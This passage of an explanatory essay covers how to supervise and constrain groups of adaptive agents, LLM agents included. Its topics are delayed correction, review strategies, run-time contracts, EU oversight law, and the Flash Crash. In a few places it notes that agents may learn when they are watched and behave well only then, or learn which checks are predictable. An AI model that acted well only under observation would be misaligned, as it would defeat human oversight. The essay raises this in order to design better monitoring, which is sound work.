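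Twenty-one people steered 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it at once. The operator could broadcast a heading, but each robot received it with a large random error. Every two seconds, each robot then averaged its heading with those of its neighbours, so connected robots gradually converged on one direction. A new heading command brought the errors back.

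Each person did the task three times. One run had no delay. In another, messages took 10 seconds each way, so people saw the effect of a command only after 20 seconds. The third run had the same delay, plus a display that projected each robot's position forward to when a new command would take effect.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
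| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Coverage of target-rich areas (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |

(Connectedness is zero if the swarm has split into separate groups, and generally rises as more robots are within range of each other.)

The delay made people wait between commands, and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence. But people found the most targets without a delay, when their swarms were least connected. The delay also made them steer by old information, so comparing the first two columns can't separate the benefit of waiting from the harm of steering that way.

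The predictive display comes closer to separating them, because it restored much of the missing information while people still gave few commands. It recovered about two thirds of the lost targets and half of the lost coverage, but people found no more targets than they had without a delay. Waiting seems to have improved the swarm's cohesion, but there is no sign that it improved the result. A cleaner test would show people the robots' current positions and still make them wait.

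The right waiting time also depends on what needs to settle. Operators could order the robots to keep a set distance from their neighbours, which stopped the swarm from scattering but interfered with the averaging. The swarms of operators who often gave this order covered more ground but strayed further from the intended heading. Operators who seldom gave it let the swarm agree on a direction after 74% of heading commands. Both groups found about the same number of targets.

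A supervisor of software agents can estimate how long to wait before intervening from a forced-change test, which measures how long a group takes to return to normal. Waiting only makes sense for a group that does return to normal, and the two Amazon booksellers' prices instead got steadily worse when they were left alone.

### Correcting too late

Suppose a supervisor wants a group of agents to charge $100, but they are charging $110. Every day the supervisor tells them to change the price by half the error shown in the latest report. If the report is up to date, the error shrinks from $10 to $5, then $2.50, then $1.25.

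If the report is five days old, the supervisor keeps cutting the price after it reaches $100 on the second day, and after a week it is $22.50 too low. The supervisor then raises it for too long, and by day 17 it is $46 too high. Each correction looks reasonable given the report, but together they increase the error from $10 to $46.

The rule in this example is

next error = present error − α × (error ℓ days ago)

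where α is the strength of the correction and ℓ is the delay. The error dies out only if α is positive and below 2 sin(π/(4ℓ + 2)). This limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one day, 0.618 with two and about 0.285 with five. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the strongest safe correction. A supervisor stuck with five-day-old reports could use an α of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which would bring the price within $1 of the target in ten days and keep it there.

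*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) derives this limit in a model where agents influence each other while a checker pulls them towards the truth. If the agents also respond to one another using equally old information, their adjustments and the checker's count towards the same limit. A supervisor therefore has less room to correct agents that are already correcting each other.

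The paper first appeared in June as *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*. Its September revision has a more cautious title, and the experiments justify the caution. In one experiment, language-model agents estimated numerical quantities. A program outside the models calculated a correction for each agent with α at 0.5, and the prompt told the agents to follow it, along with their peers' estimates. With a delay of five rounds, the group's average was clearly too high at one point and clearly too low at another in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Without a delay, this happened in at most 4% of runs. The program's rule would have produced these swings by itself, so the result shows that language models can pass on an oscillation but doesn't show that ordinary checking creates one.

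Itkin then tested a setup closer to ordinary checking. Three agents answered 400 factual questions while seeing wrong answers from four fixed peers, and a checker commented on either their current answers or their answers from five rounds earlier. The delay hardly changed how often the agents were clearly wrong. The rate went from 11.8% to 11.1% on one set of questions and stayed at 7.8% on the other. The agents declined to answer so often that Itkin couldn't tell whether the delay made their accuracy more or less variable.

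Late correction is probably most dangerous for quantities that can overshoot, such as prices, stock levels and workloads. A factual answer, such as the name of a capital city, can't overshoot, but an outdated correction could still lead an agent to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Forecasts that the agents can see

A supervisor whose reports arrive late could act on a forecast instead, but agents who learn of the forecast may respond to it. Suppose 60% of drivers would take the first of two roads if they heard no forecast, and the supervisor announces 60%. For each percentage point the forecast is above 40%, 1% of all drivers switch to the second road, so 20% switch and only 40% take the first. If the supervisor announces 40% the next day, nobody switches and 60% take the first road, so a supervisor who always announces the previous day's result will be wrong every day.

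Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that better modelling can't remove this problem. Their subject is AI systems released among people, institutions and other AI systems, but much of their argument also applies to a supervisor's forecasts. Data gathered before a system's release can't show how others will respond to the release. Those who expect a prediction may adapt to it, so predicting can itself affect what they do. The possible joint responses are too numerous to model, and the usual simplification of treating the other agents as fixed leaves out the adaptation that needs to be predicted. Trivedi and colleagues add that even a perfect forecast wouldn't entitle anyone to impose an outcome on people who had no chance to contest it.

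A forecast can allow for its own effect, which is the best reply to the point about adapting to predictions. If the supervisor announces 50%, ten drivers in a hundred switch, and 50% take the first road, as announced. Such a self-fulfilling forecast always exists if small changes in the announcement cause only small changes in traffic, but it may not exist if drivers react abruptly. For example, if they all take the first road whenever the forecast is 40% or lower, and all avoid it otherwise, every announcement is wrong. The perfectly rational players in Foster and Young's theorem switch abruptly like this, whereas agents that choose partly at random tend to respond more smoothly.

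This reply doesn't account for new kinds of responses. The supervisor has to know how drivers respond to announcements to find the 50% forecast, and that knowledge becomes obsolete when agents invent a new way of responding. Trivedi and colleagues concede that responses to a weakly capable system may be small enough to keep the errors within bounds, and that responses are "predictable in kind" even when the details are uncertain. That may be enough for a supervisor who needs only an average or a bound, but forecasting single actions will probably get harder as agents become more capable.

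Once agents learn to anticipate the supervisor's interventions, a simulated copy of the group has to include the supervisor too. This is much easier if the supervisor follows a written rule for intervening, because the rule can run inside the copy. But the timing of checks should be hard to predict, since agents that learn when they are being watched may behave well only then.

### Staying ready to step in

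Even a well-timed intervention requires someone who is ready to make it. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state, yet they still have to take over when something goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them.

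Two habits can weaken human oversight. With *automation bias*, people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. With *approval fatigue*, they stop paying attention to requests because there are so many. Approval fatigue could develop because careless approval rarely leads to a mistake. If one request in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.5% of the time, and may not hear about the harmful requests until much later.

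Adaptive agents probably make it harder to stay ready to intervene. Richard and colleagues argue that when agents delegate work to each other, they act faster and on a larger scale, which leaves less time between a failure and its consequences. But they didn't assess whether people can supervise such systems effectively, because that would require experiments with human operators. Mitchell and colleagues' paper is also a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older automation or from people using chatbots.

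Their suggested remedies include slowing people down at important decisions, rotating overseers before they tire, and giving them regular practice in the work they oversee. To measure readiness, supervisors could also plant a few harmless faults and record how many their reviewers catch.

### What developers check and what they skip

Software developers already have to decide how closely to watch their agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers did most of their oversight before and after an agent's work. Beforehand, they restricted what the agent could do, planned the work with it and split the task into small pieces they could test separately. Afterwards, they read the changes and ran tests.

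They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never went out of their way to read its reasoning. Some relied on cues such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable. One developer found that a redirected agent didn't get back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers checked their agents' work more closely when more was at stake. One working on serious software said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." For prototypes, some let their agents run without restrictions.

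Developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. Many treated a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Both shortcuts are riskier when agents work in groups. A plan describes what an agent intended before the others acted, and every agent's tests can pass even though the parts don't fit together. An agent asked for a fix may also change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix, which makes it tempting to take shortcuts again.

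The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have since become able to work alone for much longer. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers skipped live monitoring partly because they gave their agents small, quick tasks. If so, skipping it makes less sense for an agent that works all day.

### Four ways to spend limited attention

A supervisor can approve every action, check a random sample, respond to alerts or review the agents' work at set points. To compare these options, suppose a group of agents takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and checking each action takes a minute. Suppose an automatic alarm flags 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones.

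| Method | Time per day | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 1,000 minutes | All 10 before they happen, if the reviewer never slips |
| Check a random 5% | 50 minutes | One every two days, on average |
| Check every alert | 29 minutes | 9 a day, before they happen if flagged actions have to wait |
| Review the combined result twice, for 30 minutes each time | 60 minutes | Only those with effects visible in the result, and only afterwards |

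**Approving every action** gives the supervisor a chance to stop any harmful one, including kinds that nobody foresaw, but in this example it would take more than 16 hours a day. An approved action may also be out of date by the time it happens. If an agent's best action has a 5% chance of changing each minute, an action that waits 10 minutes for approval has a 40% chance of no longer being the best. Approving actions one at a time can still miss harm that builds up across agents, like the three permitted $15 payments that together broke a $40 cap. This method is best kept for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database.

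Sampling misses most individual mistakes but often finds recurring ones. If one fault causes 10 harmful actions a day, a 5% sample has a 97% chance of including at least one of them within a week. Reviewers can also use the sample to estimate how often the agents go wrong and to stay familiar with their ordinary work. The sample has to be random so that agents can't learn which actions will escape inspection.

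**Alerts** take the least time here, but 20 of the 29 are false. They also catch only what someone thought to look for. In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested a system that checks work as it passes from one agent to another and stops the process if the work breaks a written rule, such as a limit on discounts. The test covered six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each. Of 94 stops, 35 were false alarms caused by faults in the checking system. If those stops count as failed work, the groups with checks did worse than those without in four of the six workflows.

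The first version of Elina's paper reported improvements in all six, partly because the scoring for three of them treated every early stop as a success. Elina, who works for the company behind the system, published the correction and has since fixed the faults, but has not reported a new live test. The workflows also contained planted errors. Errors would probably be rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the alerts would be false.

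**Reviewing at set points** lets the supervisor judge the combined result, which the other methods can miss, and gives the agents time to settle. But the agents may build on a mistake until the next review. The best interval balances the effort of reviewing against the harm from finding faults late. Suppose a review takes 10 minutes and finds every fault, a fault appears every 500 minutes on average, and each minute it goes unnoticed adds a minute of repair work. Reviewing every T minutes then takes an average of 10/T minutes of review and T/1,000 minutes of added repair per minute, and the total is lowest when T is 100.

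If faults become four times as frequent, the best interval between reviews only halves, to 50 minutes. But if the group needs an hour to settle after each correction, a supervisor who returns after 50 minutes will be judging agents that are still responding to the previous correction. Reducing how much the agents adapt may then help more than reviewing them more often.

The methods miss different things, so combining them makes sense. A supervisor could approve irreversible actions, set alerts on firm limits, sample the remaining actions at random, and review the combined result once the agents' behavior has had time to settle. The alerts could also trigger automatic pauses, which the next section discusses.

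### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to make human oversight possible. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include some safety components of products and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

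- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely by biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

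**Article 14 does not apply yet.** Under an amending regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates.

Many groups of agents will fall outside the article even then. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They also consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems designed to run largely without people. The article doesn't specify how many agents one person may oversee, how quickly an overseer must be able to respond, or what a safe halt means for several interacting agents, where stopping one can change what is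 best for the others.

Learning after release raises another difficulty. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the new rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether an agent that rewrites its own instructions has changed its design in this sense. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

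## Limiting how agents adapt so that they stay predictable

A supervisor who can't keep up with a group's changes can restrict which changes the agents make, or when they make them. Mathematical proofs support some of these restrictions, but the proofs usually cover much simpler agents than those now in use.

### Checking a plan after every change

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) proposes agents that keep learning but check after each change that they still obey fixed rules. The name comes from Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human or allow one to come to harm. No program can test a rule that general, so the designer has to replace it with specific ones, such as "Never delete a user's file."

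Each agent's plan is a *finite-state machine*, which lists its possible states, the actions allowed in each, and the conditions for moving between states. Gordon's example has a lander and two rovers on another planet. The far rover collects samples and hands them to the second rover, which delivers them to the lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth. Under one rule, the second rover must not deliver while the lander is transmitting, which is an *invariance* property (something never happens). Under another, the lander must eventually receive whenever the far rover delivers, which is a *response* property (one event always leads to another).

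Before launch, a program called a model checker combines the three plans into a joint plan and searches every state that plan can reach for rule violations. After launch, the agents take turns learning, and the one with the most computing power repeats the check after every change. If a change breaks a rule, the agent that made it repairs its plan or tries a different change.

Some changes don't need a new check. Gordon proves that removing a transition between states, or narrowing the conditions that allow it, preserves every rule the plan already obeyed. This may seem wrong for response properties, since a deletion could cut the path from a delivery to its receipt. But a plan amounts to a set of permitted action sequences. A deletion only shrinks the set, and every sequence left in it obeyed the rules before. So if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can drop transmission from its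 plan immediately. (It should still check that the plan permits something, because a plan that permits nothing breaks no rules.)

Adding a transition carries no such guarantee, because it may lead to a forbidden action. Moving a condition from one existing transition to another is safer in a single plan, where it preserves invariance properties because no new action becomes possible. It can still break a response property by letting the agent loop forever without responding. When agents keep separate plans, moving a condition can break invariance properties too, because a move that is harmless in one plan can make a new combination of actions possible. Agents that learn separately can therefore skip the check only for deletions and narrowings.

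For all other changes, Gordon saves time by rechecking only what the change could affect. In one test, three agents with 45 states each had a joint plan of about 91,000 states. On a workstation from the late 1990s, rebuilding this plan and checking an invariance property took 0.4 seconds, while the incremental method took less than 0.002 seconds. For response properties, the incremental method cut the time from 0.77 seconds to 0.09 seconds.

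Gordon also reports a half-billion-fold speed-up, but for a much narrower case, in which all the agents share one plan and the change widens an existing transition. A quick test took six millionths of a second, while a full check took 48 minutes. The full check found more than 12,000 violations per run on average, whereas the quick test returned only "safe" or "avoid", and half of its results were false alarms. Gordon argues that an agent can tolerate this because it can test many other changes in the time saved. But the quick test doesn't work for agents that learn separately, which are the hardest to predict.

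### Why the proofs do not carry over to neural networks

Gordon's proofs apply only if an agent changes one transition and leaves the rest of its plan unchanged. Training a neural network usually changes many parameters at once, and each parameter can affect behaviour in many situations, so no ordinary training step corresponds to deleting a transition.

A network also lacks a list of states that a checker could search. If a language model's state is the text it has read so far, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible states after reading 100 tokens. Gordon mentions a successful check of a system with 10^120 states, but that check used techniques for shrinking the search that work only on some systems. Even small plans become a problem in large groups, because ten agents whose plans have 45 states each have 3.4 × 10^16 joint states.

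Another obstacle is that Gordon's method doesn't cover plans with probabilities. When a model chooses its words partly at random, almost any word may have some chance of appearing, so a rule that something never happens would have to become a limit on how likely it is.

The proofs can still apply to ordinary software around the network. For example, a fixed program that decides which tools a coding agent may use, and in what order, can be a finite-state machine. Removing a permission from that program can't make a forbidden action possible, whatever the network has learned. But this guarantee doesn't cover which permitted actions the agent will choose. An agent that can no longer edit a file may start doing something it was always allowed to do but rarely did.

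### Separate workspaces and staggered updates

Supervisors can also limit how much one agent's learning disturbs the rest by giving agents separate workspaces or having them share fewer resources. This reduces the impact in the settling test, where small errors die out if (N − 1) × impact × change rate is below the learning rate. In the earlier example, where the impact was 0.02, a hundred agents working together end up wrong about 90% of the time. If the supervisor divides them into ten separate groups of ten, the errors die out.

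However, the groups have to be almost completely separate. If each agent also affects the 90 agents in other groups, errors start spreading again once that effect exceeds about 0.0002. With twenty groups of five, the threshold is nearly six times as high.

Separate agents can't build on each other's work, and somebody has to combine the results. They may also duplicate work, as Cursor's planning agents did. Separation also doesn't stop copies of one model from making the same mistake at the same time.

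Staggering the updates, so that only one agent or part of the group changes at a time, addresses a separate problem, which is that agents can keep failing to coordinate when they all change at once. In the matching game, two fast learners that started out mismatched stayed that way because they always switched at the same time. If only one switches, they match.

The drivers who choose between two roads show the same effect. If their response strength a is 10 and they all adjust every day, the first road's share ends up swinging between 69% and 11%. If half adjust on odd days and half on even days, the share goes from 20% to 42%, then 41%, and settles at 40%. Each day's reaction is only about half as strong, so the share barely overshoots.

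Slowing every agent down is less useful when mistakes spread from one agent to another. Running all the agents at a tenth of the speed divides both their change rates and their learning rates by ten, so the result of the settling test stays the same. But outside events still arrive as often as before. In the earlier group of ten, occasional outside events left the agents wrong about 4% of the time, and this would rise to about 16% at a tenth of the speed.

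It would help more if the agents tested changes in a copy of the group and adopted only those that worked. This lowers the change rate without lowering the learning rate. In a group of twelve, reducing the change rate from 1 to 0.8 cuts the number of new mistakes that each mistake causes from 1.1 to 0.88, so the mistakes die out.

Whether a supervisor can impose such limits depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, platforms where several organisations agree on shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can schedule updates for all its own agents. On a shared platform the members would have to agree on a schedule, and on the open internet nobody can enforce one.

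### Rewards that bring learning to a stop

Designers can also choose rewards for which game theorists have proved that learning converges. The simplest choice is to reward every agent with the whole team's result. If agents change their actions one at a time, and only when the change raises the team's result, the group can never return to an earlier combination of actions, because the result would have to fall. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, so they must stop after at most 1,023 changes.

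The agents may settle on a poor outcome. For example, two hunters who share their catch can get stuck hunting hares, because their total catch falls if only one of them switches to hunting the stag.

A shared reward also gives each agent very noisy feedback. If the results of 100 agents each vary randomly by about one unit per round, their total varies by about ten. An agent that improves its own result by one unit must then average about 100 rounds before the noise is as small as the improvement. The designer can remove much of this noise by subtracting from each agent's reward the result the team would have achieved without that agent. The guarantee still holds, because an agent's own action doesn't affect the amount subtracted. But estimating how the team would have done without each agent may be hard.

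Shared rewards are suitable for teams but not for competitors. If rival sellers each received a share of their total profit, they would have a reason to keep prices high, so the group might become more predictable at its customers' expense.

### Contracts that check each handover

A *run-time contract* checks each agent's output against fixed conditions before another agent uses it, without restricting how the agents learn. Elina's system, Maat, keeps these conditions, such as price limits, approved customers and required fields, in a file called the anchor. An ordinary program compares each output with the anchor without using a language model, so the same output in the same circumstances gets the same result, however much the agent that produced it has learned in the meantime.

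Maat has seven general checks, including one for missing fields, one for names or values that change as they move through the workflow, and one that cuts off agents that keep failing. It also applies business rules. In a demonstration, a pricing agent gave a 40% discount where the contract allowed 10%. The arithmetic was right and the document was complete, so only a business rule could catch the discount.

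The test covered 522 runs, all with the model Claude Haiku 4.5. Apart from the 35 false alarms, Maat stopped a workflow 59 times. In 45 of these cases it caught the error that Elina had planted, in 13 it caught an error that nobody had planted, and in one it correctly referred a case that the agent couldn't decide. One of the planted errors had inflated an insurance payout from €810 to €1,310.

The checker's own memory caused 22 of the false alarms. Maat counted failures from earlier trials and became stricter because of them. At its strictest setting, it required a record of where each piece of information came from, but failed to recognise the records the agents had supplied. In another eight cases, it treated a correct empty answer, such as a patient having no known allergies, as missing information.

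Maat raised quality scores by 8% to 29% in five of the six workflows, not counting runs that ended in false alarms. The score hardly changed in the sixth, software development, where the agents kept returning to the original specification and could recover the facts themselves. These figures suggest what a checker without false alarms might achieve, but some are based on very few runs, such as the 9 of 25 that remained for the hospital workflow.

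A contract can't catch a false statement that breaks no rule, and it can fail to enforce a shared limit if two requests arrive together. Suppose a customer with a $40 cap has already received $15, and two agents each ask to pay another $15. If each check counts only the original $15, both requests pass and the total reaches $45. To prevent this, the checker has to reserve the money for one request before checking the next.

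When a check never fires, the work may be fine, but Elina points out that the rule may also be checking the wrong field, or that nobody has yet made the error it looks for. A supervisor can test the rule by occasionally planting a violation.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Automatic pauses stop all the agents at once when something appears to be going wrong. The US stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, often called the Flash Crash, shows what such a pause can do. Staff from the US futures regulator (CFTC) and the US securities regulator (SEC) investigated the crash together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their final findings to 30 September 2010, and *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the executive summary.

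The crash began with the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Worries about European debt had already pushed prices down that day, and the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen by more than half. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of this size by the same company had taken more than five hours, with some orders entered by hand and others placed by programs that also took account of price and time.

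Other programs then reacted to the sale, and to each other:

1. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, bought some of the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300.
2. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all.
3. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.
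4. Other firms bought the cheap E-Minis and sold shares or index funds at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.
5. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price dropped by another 1.7%.

In four and a half minutes the E-Mini lost more than 5%.

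This loop resembles the booksellers' price spiral. If each contract the program sells leads to k further trades within the minute, the program sells an extra 0.09 × (1 + k) contracts in the next minute. Once k passes about 10, each sale leads to more than one new sale, so the program's sales keep growing. A k that high is plausible, because the high-frequency traders were trading about 135 contracts for every one they kept.

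The programs did not have to learn anything for this to happen. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and Samadi, compared trading records from that day with those from the three days before and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers came forward. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a similar pause, during which traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. This lets buy orders build up while nobody is reselling contracts.

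The selling program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 or so over the next six minutes. Prices rose during those minutes even though the program was selling faster than before, which suggests that the crash depended on how other traders reacted as well as on the sale. However, a single event can't show that the pause was necessary for prices to recover.

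Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which made things worse. These stopped a firm's programs when prices moved too far, so that staff could find out what was happening. But sell orders kept arriving, and with so many buyers gone, some were matched only with placeholder quotes set far from the market price. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

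When a firm paused its own trading, it protected itself but removed a trader the others relied on, whereas the exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together. Pausing one misbehaving agent is likewise likely to cause trouble among the agents that depend on it. US regulators soon extended coordinated pauses to individual stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June they approved a five-minute halt across all US markets for any stock that moves 10% within five minutes.

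### Do trading halts calm markets?

Longer trading halts at a publicly known threshold can make investors sell sooner. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if its CSI 300 index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. According to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016), investors who feared being locked in rushed to sell after the first halt, and the index reached the second limit within seven minutes. China abandoned the rule within days. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) find that these halts did not stabilise the market and that they delayed how prices adjusted to new information.

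*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) describes a model of this "magnet effect" by the economist Chen and three co-authors. Investors can't sell during a halt, so some sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the threshold and makes a halt more likely. Chen and colleagues also studied E-Mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Volatility rose as the market approached the threshold, and rose faster the closer it came. This fits the model, but markets tend to be more volatile after a large fall anyway, so the data alone support the model less than they seem to. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) says the effects of halts are still controversial.

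The five-second pause in 2010 gave traders much less reason to sell early than the Chinese rule did, because nobody would have been locked in for long. It also responded to a cascade in progress rather than to the size of the day's fall, as the Chinese rule did. Chen recommends setting thresholds wide enough for a market's normal volatility and looking for direct signs of disorder, rather than relying on price alone. In March 2020, the US market halted four times in ten days, although Chen found no obvious sign that it was malfunctioning.

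Software agents could behave like the Chinese investors. If they know that all work stops when a shared computing budget runs low, each has a reason to use computing time early. A short pause that preserves each agent's work in progress gives them less reason to hurry.

Agents may also learn to exploit a limit. China limits the daily price change of most shares, normally to 10%. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* reports that large investors pushed prices up to this limit and profited by selling the next day.

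### What the limits cost

| Method | Guarantee, if its conditions hold | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking plans after learning | The plan obeys the listed rules | The agent needs a plan small enough to search | An agent does something its plan forbids |
| Separate workspaces | Errors stay within one workspace | Duplicated work and trouble combining results | A change in one workspace alters what is best in another |
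| Staggered updates | Each agent learns while the others stay fixed | Slower response to outside events | As many agents change in each round as in the last |
| Shared rewards | The agents eventually stop changing | Noisy feedback, and perhaps a poor result | The team's result falls after an agent's "improvement" |
| Run-time contracts | No handover breaks a written rule | False alarms stop good work | Planted violations get through, or most stops are false alarms |
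| Automatic pauses | Nothing happens during the pause | Lost time | Activity surges as the threshold approaches |

The main objection to such limits is that people use adaptive agents because they can't specify the right behaviour in advance. An agent that is only allowed to delete parts of its plan can't add a useful new action. The slowed group of ten was wrong four times as often. A predictable group may do worse than an unpredictable one if conditions change quickly.

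But a supervisor can often limit the outcome without restricting how the agents learn. When the drivers respond very strongly (a = 35), traffic is chaotic and their average cost is 0.42, compared with 0.24 at equilibrium. Suppose barriers let at most 60% of drivers onto the first road and at most 80% onto the second, and send the rest the other way. The first road's share then always stays between 20% and 60%, and the average cost can't exceed 0.28 on any day. Nobody can predict how busy the first road will be three weeks from now, but these limits hold however the drivers learn.

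A bound like this still depends on the supervisor's knowledge of the roads. If roadworks double the cost of the first road, the equilibrium moves from 40% to 25%. The barriers still allow drivers to reach the new equilibrium, while a rule fixing the share at 40% would prevent it. But the worst possible average cost is now 0.50, so someone has to notice the roadworks and reset the barriers.
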